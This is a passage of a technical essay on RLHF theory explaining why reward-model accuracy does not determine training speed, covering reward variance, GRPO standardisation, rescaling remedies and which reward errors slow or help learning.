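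$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}\;\le\;24\,L^2J^2\;\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}.$$

They describe this as the objective's higher derivatives vanishing along with its gradient, so the landscape is flat near the starting point as well as at it. The exponent of 4/3 makes a large difference. A quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own 4/3 power takes 27 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 1, and 297 units to grow from 0.000001 to 1.

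The resulting theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount $\gamma$. It holds for language models that generate token by token, under gradient flow:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x')}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x',y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

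The variance on the right is averaged over the training prompts and measured on the initial policy $\pi_{\theta(0)}$. The reward on the left can be any reward function, including the ground truth, and the prompt need not be a training prompt. This is because no reward can increase much on any prompt if the policy's parameters have hardly changed. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so the minimum time applies to perfectly accurate and inaccurate reward models alike.

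### How strong is the guarantee?

With an exponent of −1/3, a thousandfold drop in reward variance raises the guaranteed minimum time only tenfold. The cube root seems to be partly an artefact of the proof. The gradient is the average of each answer's advantage times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and Razin and colleagues show that the second factor has length at most $2LJ$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $2LJ$ times the average absolute advantage, which can't exceed the square root of the reward variance. If we follow the same steps with this bound, we get an exponent of −1/2, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time about 32-fold.

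In more specific settings, low variance can slow learning much more. The 2023 paper analyses a linear classifier that starts out favouring wrong labels equally. The time reinforcement learning takes to classify the input correctly grows at least in proportion to one over the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes learning take roughly a thousand times longer. With supervised fine-tuning, the time grows only with the logarithm of one over the variance.

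The constant weakens the guarantee further. It divides the minimum time by the square of the answer length, which is 250,000 for answers of 500 tokens. The Jacobian also enters as a square. It is fixed for a tabular policy but can change as a neural network trains. Razin and colleagues concede that in theory it could grow enough to offset low reward variance, but they take the close relationship between variance and reward gains in their experiments as evidence that this doesn't happen in practice. The KL coefficient $\lambda$ hardly matters. With rewards between −1 and 1, no gain can exceed 2, and the term containing $\lambda$ makes a difference only if $\lambda$ is above 10, which is a very heavy penalty for rewards this small.

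The theorem's minimum time can be far below the real time, as the five-answer example shows. If each answer is a single token, $L$ and $J$ are both 1, and the theorem guarantees that a gain of 0.1 in ground truth reward takes at least 0.013 units of time with reward model 1 and 0.002 with reward model 2. At the initial speed of learning, the same gain would take about 180 units with reward model 1 and 6 with reward model 2. The theorem correctly implies that low variance rules out fast learning, but a developer can't use it to predict how long a run will take.

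Some later work treats this minimum as the actual training time, up to a constant. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), which proposes a way to divide sampled answers among prompts, does this and concludes that raising the variance shortens training. Raising the variance lowers the minimum, but the actual time could stay the same, for instance if the extra variance came from a very rare answer or from scores unrelated to quality.

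High reward variance guarantees fast learning only under a further assumption. *MMR1* (2025), on training models to reason about images and text, proves that one policy gradient step raises the expected reward by at least a constant times the reward variance. The proof assumes that the squared length of the gradient is at least some fixed fraction of the variance. In the five-answer example, the squared length is 12% of the variance for reward model 2 but only 2% for reward model 1, whose variance comes mostly from E. If nearly all the variance comes from one rare answer, the fraction is about equal to that answer's probability. A language model has an enormous number of very unlikely answers, so a fraction that held for every reward model would be close to zero.

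The theorem also uses only the variance at the start of training, and the variance can shrink as training goes on. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes cases in which a proxy with lower initial variance than the ground truth trains the policy faster. Under the ground truth, the policy first moves towards mediocre answers that it already gives fairly often. Once it gives little else, its scores are nearly all alike, and progress stalls.

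## A perfectly accurate reward model can be the slower teacher

Low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is, and a perfectly accurate reward model can have very low variance. Razin and colleagues use these two facts to prove a theorem about pairs of reward models. Training with one model, which ranks every answer correctly, takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in ground truth reward, while training with the other, which ranks almost every pair of answers incorrectly, produces the same gain in a limited time.

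As before, $t_\gamma$ is the time a policy needs to gain $\gamma$ on a prompt $x$, counted here in ground truth reward, which starts at an average of $V_{\mathrm{G}}(0)$. The theorem assumes that some answer $y^\gamma$ has a ground truth reward above $V_{\mathrm{G}}(0)+\gamma$, because a policy's average can't rise above its best answer. Then, for any initial tabular policy, two reward models exist:

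- The first is perfectly accurate. For any number $T\ge 1$, however large, one can choose it so that
$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;2|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\,T.$$
- The second has an accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, and yet
$$t_\gamma\;\le\;\frac{4|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\rho)^4}\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma|x)}-\frac{1}{\rho}\Big),\qquad \rho=\frac{V_{\mathrm{G}}(0)+\gamma+1}{r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y^\gamma)+1}.$$

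Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of training prompts and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. $\rho$ is a probability of $y^\gamma$ high enough to guarantee the gain even if every other answer has the worst possible reward, −1. The second time is on the order of one over the initial probability of the good answer.

Both accuracies count all pairs of answers equally. Reward model 2 has an accuracy of 40%, exactly the limit for five answers. For a language model, the limit is practically zero.

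### How to build the two reward models

The slow model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to give, while keeping them in the right order. An easy way to build one is to multiply the ground truth by a tiny number. Reward model 1 follows the same pattern, and its one large gap in scores involves an answer that the policy almost never gives. Small gaps between the likely answers keep the reward variance low, which raises the minimum training time. For a tabular policy, that minimum is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so halving every gap doubles it.

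The fast model takes more work, because proving that training is fast means following the policy all the way to its target. A simplified case shows the main idea. Suppose the reward model gives the good answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of −1. Let $p$ be the probability of the good answer and $q_z$ that of each other answer $z$. The average score is $2p-1$, so the good answer has an advantage of $2(1-p)$ and the others have an advantage of $-2p$. Under gradient flow on a single prompt, without a KL penalty, this gives

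$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2\Big[(1-p)^2+\sum_z q_z^2\Big].$$

Since the bracket is at least $(1-p)^2$, $1/p$ falls by at least $2(1-\rho)^2$ per unit of time until $p$ reaches $\rho$. The difference in the theorem's upper bound comes from how far $1/p$ has to fall, from one over the initial probability to $1/\rho$. The theorem's constant is larger than this calculation gives, presumably because the theorem also covers a small KL penalty and small differences between the lower scores.

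Those small differences determine the accuracy. A reward model can rank all the other answers in reverse order by giving them scores of −1, −0.999, −0.998 and so on. This affects which of them the policy stops producing first, but hardly affects how fast the good answer becomes more likely.

### What the bounds give for five answers

Suppose the target is a gain of 0.3. The initial policy's average ground truth reward is 0.099, so only answer A is good enough to serve as $y^\gamma$. Its initial probability is 0.1 and $\rho$ is about 0.70. For a single prompt, the upper bound for the fast model is

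$$\frac{4}{(0.30)^4}\Big(\frac{1}{0.1}-\frac{1}{0.70}\Big)\approx 4{,}200 \text{ units of time}$$

when $\rho$ is not rounded. For reward model 1, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.033, the lower bound is only 8.3 units. The bounds alone therefore don't establish that reward model 1 is the slower of the two. For its lower bound to exceed 4,200, all of its scores would have to be about 500 times smaller.

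The actual difference in speed is much clearer than this suggests. Solving the gradient flow equations numerically, without a KL penalty, gives these times for a gain of 0.3:

| Reward model | Accuracy over the ten pairs | Time to gain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 100% | about 680 |
| Reward model 2 | 40% | 4.7 |
| Reward model 2 with the scores of B to E in the correct order | 100% | 4.9 |
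| Ground truth | 100% | about 9 |

Reward model 1 takes roughly 80 times as long as its lower bound, and reward model 2 is about 900 times faster than the upper bound. The theorem shows that the difference between two reward models can be arbitrarily large, but its formulas estimate that difference poorly in a particular case.

The table also contains two fast, perfectly accurate reward models. The third row scores B at −0.7, C at −0.8, D at −0.9 and E at −1, which corrects all six of reward model 2's errors and barely changes the time. The ground truth starts slightly faster than reward model 2 but takes about twice as long, mainly because it doesn't put A as far above the rest.

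### Almost any two accuracies

The full theorem also covers less extreme cases than perfect accuracy against almost none. For almost any accuracy of the slow model, almost any accuracy of the fast one, and any distribution of test pairs, there are reward models with those accuracies, and the gap in speed between them can be arbitrarily large. So two reward models that both score 90% on a benchmark may differ enormously in speed, and replacing the benchmark's pairs with others, even on-policy ones, doesn't remove the problem.

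The word "almost" is needed because some accuracies are impossible. If three answers have the same ground truth reward, for example, a reward model can't rank just one of the three pairs incorrectly, because it either ties all three answers or separates at least two of the pairs. Razin and colleagues call an accuracy *attainable* if some reward model achieves it on the chosen test pairs. The fast model's accuracy must also be attainable with $y^\gamma$ ranked first. In the five-answer example, ranking A first guarantees an accuracy of at least 40% over all ten pairs. But if the test pairs never include A, the fast model can have an accuracy of zero.

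The theorem treats the KL penalty differently in its two halves. The slow half holds for any KL coefficient $\lambda$, while the fast half requires

$$\lambda\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma|x)\,(1-\rho)^4}{8\big(\frac{1}{2e}-2\ln\min_y\pi_{\theta(0)}(y|x)\big)}.$$

In the example, this cap is about 0.000007. The KL divergence can't exceed 6.9, because the rarest answer has a probability of one in a thousand, so the penalty is at most about 0.00005, while rewards range from −1 to 1. The proof that the inaccurate model is fast therefore effectively covers only training without a penalty. Some cap is necessary, because a heavy enough penalty would stop the policy from ever making the gain, but this one is probably much stricter than it needs to be.

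### Equally good policies can need different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can be fast for one policy and slow for another. In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that there are two reward models and two families of initial policies such that each reward model is fast for a different family and arbitrarily slow for the other. All the policies start with the same average ground truth reward, so the difference can't come from one family starting out better.

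For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. Answers F and G are both excellent, with a ground truth reward of 1, and answer H has a reward of 0. One policy gives F 10% of the time, G one time in a million, and H the rest of the time. A second policy swaps the probabilities of F and G. Both start with an average ground truth reward of about 0.1.

A reward model that scores F at 1 and the other two answers at −1 raises the first policy's ground truth reward by 0.3 in about 3 units of time. The same gain takes more than 200,000 units for the second policy, because the reward model gives nearly everything that policy produces the same score. A reward model that favours G instead raises the second policy's ground truth reward much faster than the first's.

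Both reward models order one of the three pairs correctly, so they have the same accuracy. The better choice depends entirely on which of the two excellent answers the policy already gives occasionally. Most benchmarks rank reward models without taking the policy into account, so their rankings can't show which one to choose.

The theorem uses an extreme version of the example. Each family gives one good answer with at least a fixed probability $c$, and the other with probability at most $1/T^2$. The slow time then grows in proportion to $T$, while the fast time depends on $c$ and not on $T$. Real language models rarely differ this sharply, but a smaller effect seems plausible. For example, a reward model trained to distinguish excellent essays from good ones may give nearly the same low score to everything a weak model writes.

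### Do real reward models look like this?

Both theorems show that an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces one. The extreme cases may be rare, because the Bradley-Terry loss penalises a reward model that gives a clearly better answer only a slightly higher score. Training on pairs of the policy's own answers should therefore push those answers' scores apart, though this effect is weaker when the training pairs come from other models. Razin and colleagues made the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model in their experiments by compressing the ground truth, rather than finding one among trained reward models.

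The proof that an accurate reward model can teach slowly covers more kinds of policy than the proof that another can teach quickly. The first relies on a lower bound on training time, which also holds for policies that generate token by token, although it is weaker there. The second relies on upper bounds that require a tabular policy, because the shape of the training objective doesn't guarantee steady progress and a neural network is too hard to analyze through the whole of training. Razin and colleagues name the tabular policy and exact gradients as their two main simplifications, and they rely on experiments to show that the conclusions hold without them.

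These simplifications matter because, in a tabular policy, reinforcing one good answer doesn't make similar answers more likely. A language model that gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half produces that exact answer about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. In the simplified case above, $1/p$ can't fall by more than 4 per unit of time, so the supposedly fast reward model would need more than $10^{29}$ units. Real training avoids this problem because language models share parameters between answers, so an update that favours one good answer usually favours thousands of similar ones. Each "answer" in the theorem could be read as a group of similar answers, but the proof doesn't cover this reading.

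With exact gradients, A contributes to every step in the five-answer example in proportion to its probability. In practice, a step that samples four answers misses A about 66% of the time, and then provides no direct information about the one answer that matters. An answer with a probability of one in a million would hardly ever be sampled. Razin and colleagues consider the dependence on the initial probability reasonable, since reinforcement learning generally works only if the initial policy is already somewhat competent.

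To teach quickly, reward model 2 has to rank a good answer first, and by a wide margin. Its accuracy is low because accuracy counts every pair of answers equally, and in most pairs both answers are worse than the one it favours. Its success is not surprising if we think of it as a reliable detector of answer A that ranks the other answers poorly.

The favoured answer doesn't have to be the best one, though. For a gain of 0.05, the theorem holds even if the favoured answer is B, whose ground truth reward of 0.2 is just high enough. A reward model that scores B far above every other answer achieves this small gain quickly, but then drives the policy towards giving B every time, so the policy's average ground truth reward never exceeds 0.2.

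### What the theorem refutes

Razin and colleagues say their result doesn't mean that highly accurate reward models are inherently poor teachers, because at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They still consider accuracy desirable, since more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking. In their view, the theorem describes short training runs, in which faster improvement can matter more than a better final result.

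This seems right, and it follows from the theorem's generality. One can choose the two accuracies almost freely, so the theorem also covers pairs in which the *less* accurate reward model is the slow one. It therefore gives no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. It does refute the claim that knowing the accuracies of two reward models is enough to tell which will improve the policy faster. It also refutes the weaker claim that perfect accuracy guarantees reasonable speed.

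Accuracy can also be insufficient for other reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee good results because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the test pairs, where the reward model may be wrong. That argument depends on the reward model making mistakes somewhere, whereas the argument from reward variance applies even if the reward model ranks every possible answer correctly. More or better test pairs therefore would not address it.

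### Saving human labels instead of training time

"Efficient" can also mean that training needs fewer human judgements. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, ask whether existing reward models of unknown quality can reduce that number. In their setting, people compare new answers throughout training, and the imperfect reward models help decide which answers they compare. The aim is to approach the best policy for the true human reward with as few comparisons as possible.

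Their analysis relies on the KL penalty. They define a policy's value as its average ground truth reward minus the penalty, and measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^*$ by averaging the ratio $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$ over answers from $\pi^*$. The result is 1 if the policies are identical, and very large if $\pi$ rarely gives answers that $\pi^*$ favours. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that this coverage coefficient is at most

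$$1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\lambda}\big)\cdot\frac{\text{value of }\pi^*-\text{value of }\pi}{\lambda},$$

where $\kappa(z)$ is roughly $z$ when $z$ is large. So a policy whose value is close enough to the best must also sample the answers that the best policy gives, which makes it a good source of answers for people to compare. Without the penalty this fails. A policy that always gives the second-best answer may have almost the highest possible value and still never produce the best answer.

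The algorithm that Huang and colleagues build on this uses some of its comparisons for ordinary exploration. For the rest, it takes answers from whichever policy currently looks best among those trained on the imperfect reward models and one trained on the human labels collected so far. With $W$ imperfect reward models, the total shortfall in value over $T$ comparisons at first grows in proportion to $W\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Eventually it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. The constants can be enormous. If rewards span one unit and $\lambda$ is 0.1, then $\kappa$ is about 500 million, so the bound on coverage is informative only for policies that are almost exactly optimal.

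This doesn't conflict with the results on training speed, because Huang and colleagues assume that a policy can be trained fully on each imperfect reward model, and they ignore how long that takes. They measure a reward model's quality by how far the resulting policy falls short of the best value. This shortfall doesn't follow accuracy either. In the five-answer example with $\lambda=0.1$, it is about 0.64 for reward model 1 and 0.0001 for reward model 2. Reward model 1's gaps are so small that the penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, however long training goes on.

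In small experiments, Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to summarise news articles, using a reward model based on Llama 3 8B in place of human judges. The imperfect reward models included two standard measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger T5 models. A simplified version of the algorithm ran for three rounds, and its summaries beat those of a policy trained without the imperfect reward models 52.1%, 53.3% and 54.0% of the time. They won about half the time against a policy that learned only from answers favoured by the best imperfect reward model. The benefit came early, and by the third round the policy had overtaken the imperfect reward models and the algorithm went back to collecting comparisons on the policy's own answers.

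## Does rescaling the rewards remove the problem?

Reward model 1 ranks the five answers perfectly, and training with it is slow only because its scores for the likely answers are so close together. One could object that a developer can multiply the scores to spread them out, and that the accurate reward model should then outperform less accurate ones. If so, slow, accurate reward models may not matter often in practice, because developers routinely rescale rewards and GRPO does it for every prompt.

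### Multiplying every score

With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the objection is correct. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies every advantage by $c$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. With reward model 1's scores multiplied by 30, training would initially be as fast as with reward model 2. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume all scores lie between −1 and 1, and the enlarged scores would run from −30 to 0.9.

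Razin and colleagues call multiplying the rewards a naive solution. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and when reward variance is low, noise may dominate the estimate. Multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise along with the signal. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the trends.

The noise argument is weaker than it looks, because small gaps between scores also make the sampled gradient less noisy. *MMR1* proves that the variance of the gradient estimate is at most a constant times the reward variance. If a reward model is just the ground truth divided by a thousand, multiplying its scores by a thousand returns both the signal and the sampling noise to their original size. The argument is stronger when most of the variance comes from an answer that hardly matters for learning. With reward model 1's scores multiplied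 by 30, a step that samples E uses an advantage of about −30, while A's advantage is only 0.6.

The choice of optimiser could also explain the preliminary result. Razin and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ therefore leaves Adam's update unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes Adam as scale-invariant. With Adam, multiplying the rewards does little except weaken the KL penalty relative to them, so we would expect the same trends whether or not noise is a problem.

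Adam should cancel a uniform compression of the scores for the same reason, but not an uneven one. In the time-series experiments, the data sources with the largest scale still dominated training under Adam, because averaging over the batch sets their relative weights before the optimiser acts. The same is plausibly true of prompts in an RLHF batch. The compression is uneven in Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model, which they built by multiplying the ground truth by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Those prompts contribute almost nothing to a batch, and multiplying every reward by the same factor can't correct that.

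They also tried dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average initial reward variance. Across six reward models, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, their original measure of variance still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward after one epoch. Its correlation with the gain in ground truth reward was only 0.28, compared with 0.41 under the usual normalisation. The link to proxy reward therefore seems robust to the choice of scale, but the link to ground truth reward was weak in both sets of runs.

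Fitting the scores to a fixed range doesn't help much in the five-answer example. Reward model 1 already gives E a score of −1 and A a score of 0.03, so stretching its scores to fill the range from −1 to 1 slightly less than doubles the gaps between them. Reward model 2 is still about 16 times faster, because the gap between E, a bad answer that the policy almost never gives, and the other answers takes up nearly the whole range of reward model 1's scores.

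### Dividing by the spread within a group

GRPO's standardisation is a much stronger remedy because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, using only the answers the policy has just sampled. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that with large groups, GRPO follows the ordinary policy gradient divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The table shows how this changes the initial rise in ground truth reward for the two reward models. The values are calculated for the invented example, with no KL penalty, and are not experimental results.

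| Treatment of the scores | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00056 | 0.0169 |
| Stretched to fill the range from −1 to 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0169 |
| Divided by the standard deviation over all five answers | 0.0167 | 0.0293 |
| Standardised in large groups that don't contain E | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Standardised in groups of two | 0.032 | −0.011 |

Dividing the rewards by their full standard deviation reduces reward model 2's lead in training speed from about 30 times to 1.8 times. The remaining lead comes from answer E, which inflates reward model 1's standard deviation. But 99.2% of groups of eight answers don't contain E, and without it, training is twice as fast with reward model 1, the accurate one, as with reward model 2.

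The last row is an extreme case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, so the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close the scores were. Training then depends only on the order of the answers, which is what accuracy measures. Reward model 2 initially makes the policy worse, because 81% of pairs don't contain A and the model ranks B, C and D in reverse order. Those errors did little harm when A's very large advantage outweighed them, but standardisation gives pairs without A the same advantages of +1 and −1 as pairs with A.

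So if the scores contain no noise, standardisation can remove the difference in speed between an accurate, slow reward model and an inaccurate, fast one. It would also undo the compression that Razin and colleagues used, because multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 0.001 does not change the standardised scores. The only exception is the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

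### Low variance that standardisation can't fix

Reward variance can also be low because the policy almost never gives an answer that scores differently from the rest. In the earlier example where the reward model favours answer F and the policy gives F one time in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight answers contains F. In every other group the scores are all equal, so the rewards provide no gradient even after standardising. The result that equally good policies can need different reward models therefore still holds with rescaled rewards.

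*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses the case where every reward is 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of a group's answers is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma^2$ without dividing by $\sigma$, and to $\sigma$ after dividing, so standardisation weakens the dependence on variance but doesn't remove it.

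*MMR1* claims that its result linking reward variance to progress extends to GRPO "after a rescaling of constants". One of those constants contains the standard deviation, which differs between prompts and reward models. If we carry GRPO's division by the standard deviation through the proof, the guaranteed rise in proxy reward is proportional to the standard deviation rather than the variance. This guarantee can still mislead when comparing reward models. Halving every gap between rewards halves the rise in proxy reward, but only because the same change in the policy adds half as much proxy reward. The policy and its ground truth reward change just as fast as before. The result is more useful for *MMR1*'s purpose of choosing prompts. Its rewards come from checking answers, so low variance means that nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

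### When small differences are mostly noise

Standardisation enlarges every difference between scores, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose each of the five answers can be worded in many ways, and both reward models' scores vary randomly across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is five times the gap between A and B under reward model 1, so reward model 1 scores a wording of B above a wording of A about 44% of the time. In large groups without E, this noise reduces reward model 1's standardised speed from 0.059 to 0.011. It barely affects reward model 2, which is now 2.6 times faster than reward model 1.

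But reward model 1 is no longer perfectly accurate. Its on-policy accuracy, counting only pairs of different answers, has fallen to about 58%. Reward model 2's is about 29%, so the less accurate reward model is still the faster one, though the contrast is smaller than in the theorem. A reward model can't rank the policy's answers perfectly if the gaps between their scores are mostly noise. The noise argument therefore supports a weaker claim about ordinary reward models, whose rankings are probably least reliable where the scores are close together, but it can't support the claim that a *perfectly* accurate reward model is slow under GRPO.

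*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this kind of amplification in a model trained to recommend lists of items, where the reward depends on how many people named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain no named items, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the item. One run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch avoided this. The paper treats the divergence as a worst case, since a run that also controlled the length of the lists trained normally.

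Others find that standardisation helps or makes little difference. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that it works as an adaptive step size and prove that it speeds up convergence under mild conditions. The benefit depends on prompts differing from one another. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, the results of the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

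Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with four public reward models and three small policies. The table gives the average gain in ground truth reward, along with each reward model's variance and on-policy accuracy for the Pythia policy.

| Reward model | Variance, Pythia-1B | Accuracy, Pythia-1B | Gain, Pythia-1B | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.131 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
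| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.067 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.140 |

For Pythia, one of two equally accurate reward models produced twice the gain of the other, and it had the lowest variance of the four. For the first Llama policy, the differences are within the variation between runs. Accuracy still doesn't determine which reward model teaches best, but these runs give little evidence that variance does. They also seem to have used only two answers per prompt. If so, the size of the gaps between rewards could hardly have mattered. The GRPO runs didn't include the perfectly accurate, compressed reward model, which would be the most direct test of the objection.

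### Changing the shape of the scores

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, try to raise the variance without changing the order. Their method, GRPOVI, replaces the scores $r_1\ge\dots\ge r_n$ of a group with new scores $z_1\ge\dots\ge z_n$ that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\qquad m\le z_i\le M.$$

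Here $p_i$ is the answer's probability under the initial policy, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to one, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores allowed. Because the average is fixed, maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. Problems of this type are hard in general, but Yang and colleagues prove that the best solution has at most three values. The top answers get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share a single score. An algorithm can therefore find this solution almost instantly.

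In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, scored by reward model 1, the adjustment turns rewards of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 into 1, 1, −0.30 and −1, which raises the variance about 7,500-fold. But GRPOVI then applies GRPO's usual standardisation, which cancels the change of scale and leaves only a change in the rewards' relative spacing. The advantages go from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 0.96, 0.96, −0.55 and −1.37, so the best and second-best answers now get the same advantage.

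Yang and colleagues prove that adjusting the scores in a given group never lowers the initial policy's reward variance. They infer from the minimum-time theorem that training will be faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The same answer can also get different adjusted scores in different groups, so there is no single adjusted reward model to which the theorem could apply.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a Pythia model on UltraFeedback prompts with two of the public reward models above, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, using groups of eight answers and ArmoRM as the ground truth. Across four runs of one pass each through the prompts, GRPOVI reached higher ground truth reward than GRPO after the same number of steps, with almost no extra computation per step. They show this in learning curves but give no speed-up factor. Since standardisation cancels the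 increase in scale, the gain probably comes from the three-level scores, which may discard unreliable distinctions between similar answers.

### Changing the reward model or the optimiser

Another option is to train the reward model to separate answers more widely in the first place. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging a larger margin, though they don't test it. One way is to subtract a margin $\mu$ inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

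$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\mu\big).$$

With $\mu=1$, a gap of 1 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 does without the margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart. If all the gaps grew in proportion, normalisation would cancel the effect. A margin can help only by widening the gaps between answers that the policy gives, relative to other gaps, which probably requires training pairs that resemble those answers. The margin also pushes apart the scores of answers that are nearly equal in quality, where the labels are least reliable. Razin and colleagues also suggest that combining several reward models makes a flat landscape less likely, since one may separate answers that another scores alike.

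Natural policy gradient leaves the rewards alone and changes the gradient, multiplying it by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In a tabular policy, each logit then moves at a rate equal to the answer's advantage, instead of its probability times its advantage. This greatly speeds up learning about rare answers. With exact gradients, the policy that gives F one time in a million would gain 0.3 in about 7 units of time, instead of more than 200,000. Small gaps between rewards still slow learning, however, so learning would initially be about 39 times faster with reward model 2 than with reward model 1.

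For language models, the matrix is far too large to use. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, and the method has to invert it. Entropy regularisation, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, takes much less computation, but Razin and colleagues note that it often doesn't noticeably improve language generation because there are so many possible outputs.

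## Which reward errors slow learning, which are harmless and which help

Rescaling changes all of a prompt's scores together, but a reward model can also be wrong about one answer and right about the rest. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, regardless of how the error affects training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues work out which answers gain probability under policy gradient and sort errors by their effect on the ground truth reward. They describe five types, which aren't meant to be a complete list.

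| The wrong score | The answer that gets it | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Below the policy's starting average | Any answer but the best | Harmless |
| Any | One the policy almost never gives | Harmless |
| Low | A mediocre answer, likelier than the best one | Can speed it up |
| Middling | A bad answer, likelier than the best one | Can slow it down |
| The highest | A bad answer | Can lead to reward hacking |

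### What makes an answer more likely

All five types follow from one equation. It describes a linear softmax policy, in which every answer $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a fixed list of numbers that describes it. The answer's logit is the inner product of this vector with the parameters $\theta$, so a change that raises one answer's logit also raises those of answers with similar vectors. A tabular policy is the special case in which the vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. With one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

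$$\pi(y)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2\;+\;\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A_{\mathrm{RM}}(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The term before the sum is the answer's own contribution, which for a tabular policy is its probability times its advantage. The sum is the contribution from other answers, which is zero for a tabular policy.

A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because other logits may be rising faster. For a tabular policy, Shang and colleagues derive

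$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\Big[\pi(y)A_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2A_{\mathrm{RM}}(z)\Big].$$

The sum is the average push, weighted by probability. An answer becomes more likely only if its push is above that average, so a common answer with a modest advantage can make a rare answer with a large advantage less likely.

### Errors that hardly matter

If a reward model gives an answer a wrong score that is below the policy's average at the start of training, the answer's advantage is negative. It stays negative because the average proxy reward never falls under gradient flow. Updates from that answer therefore keep lowering its logit, and it makes little difference whether its score should have been −0.7 or −0.9. The error does matter if the answer is actually the best one, and spillover from high-scoring answers can lift a low-scoring answer with similar features.

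All six of reward model 2's misordered pairs in the five-answer example are harmless types of error, so correcting them barely changed the training time. The reward model scores B, C and D below its starting average of −0.71. It scores E slightly above that average, but the policy almost never gives E.

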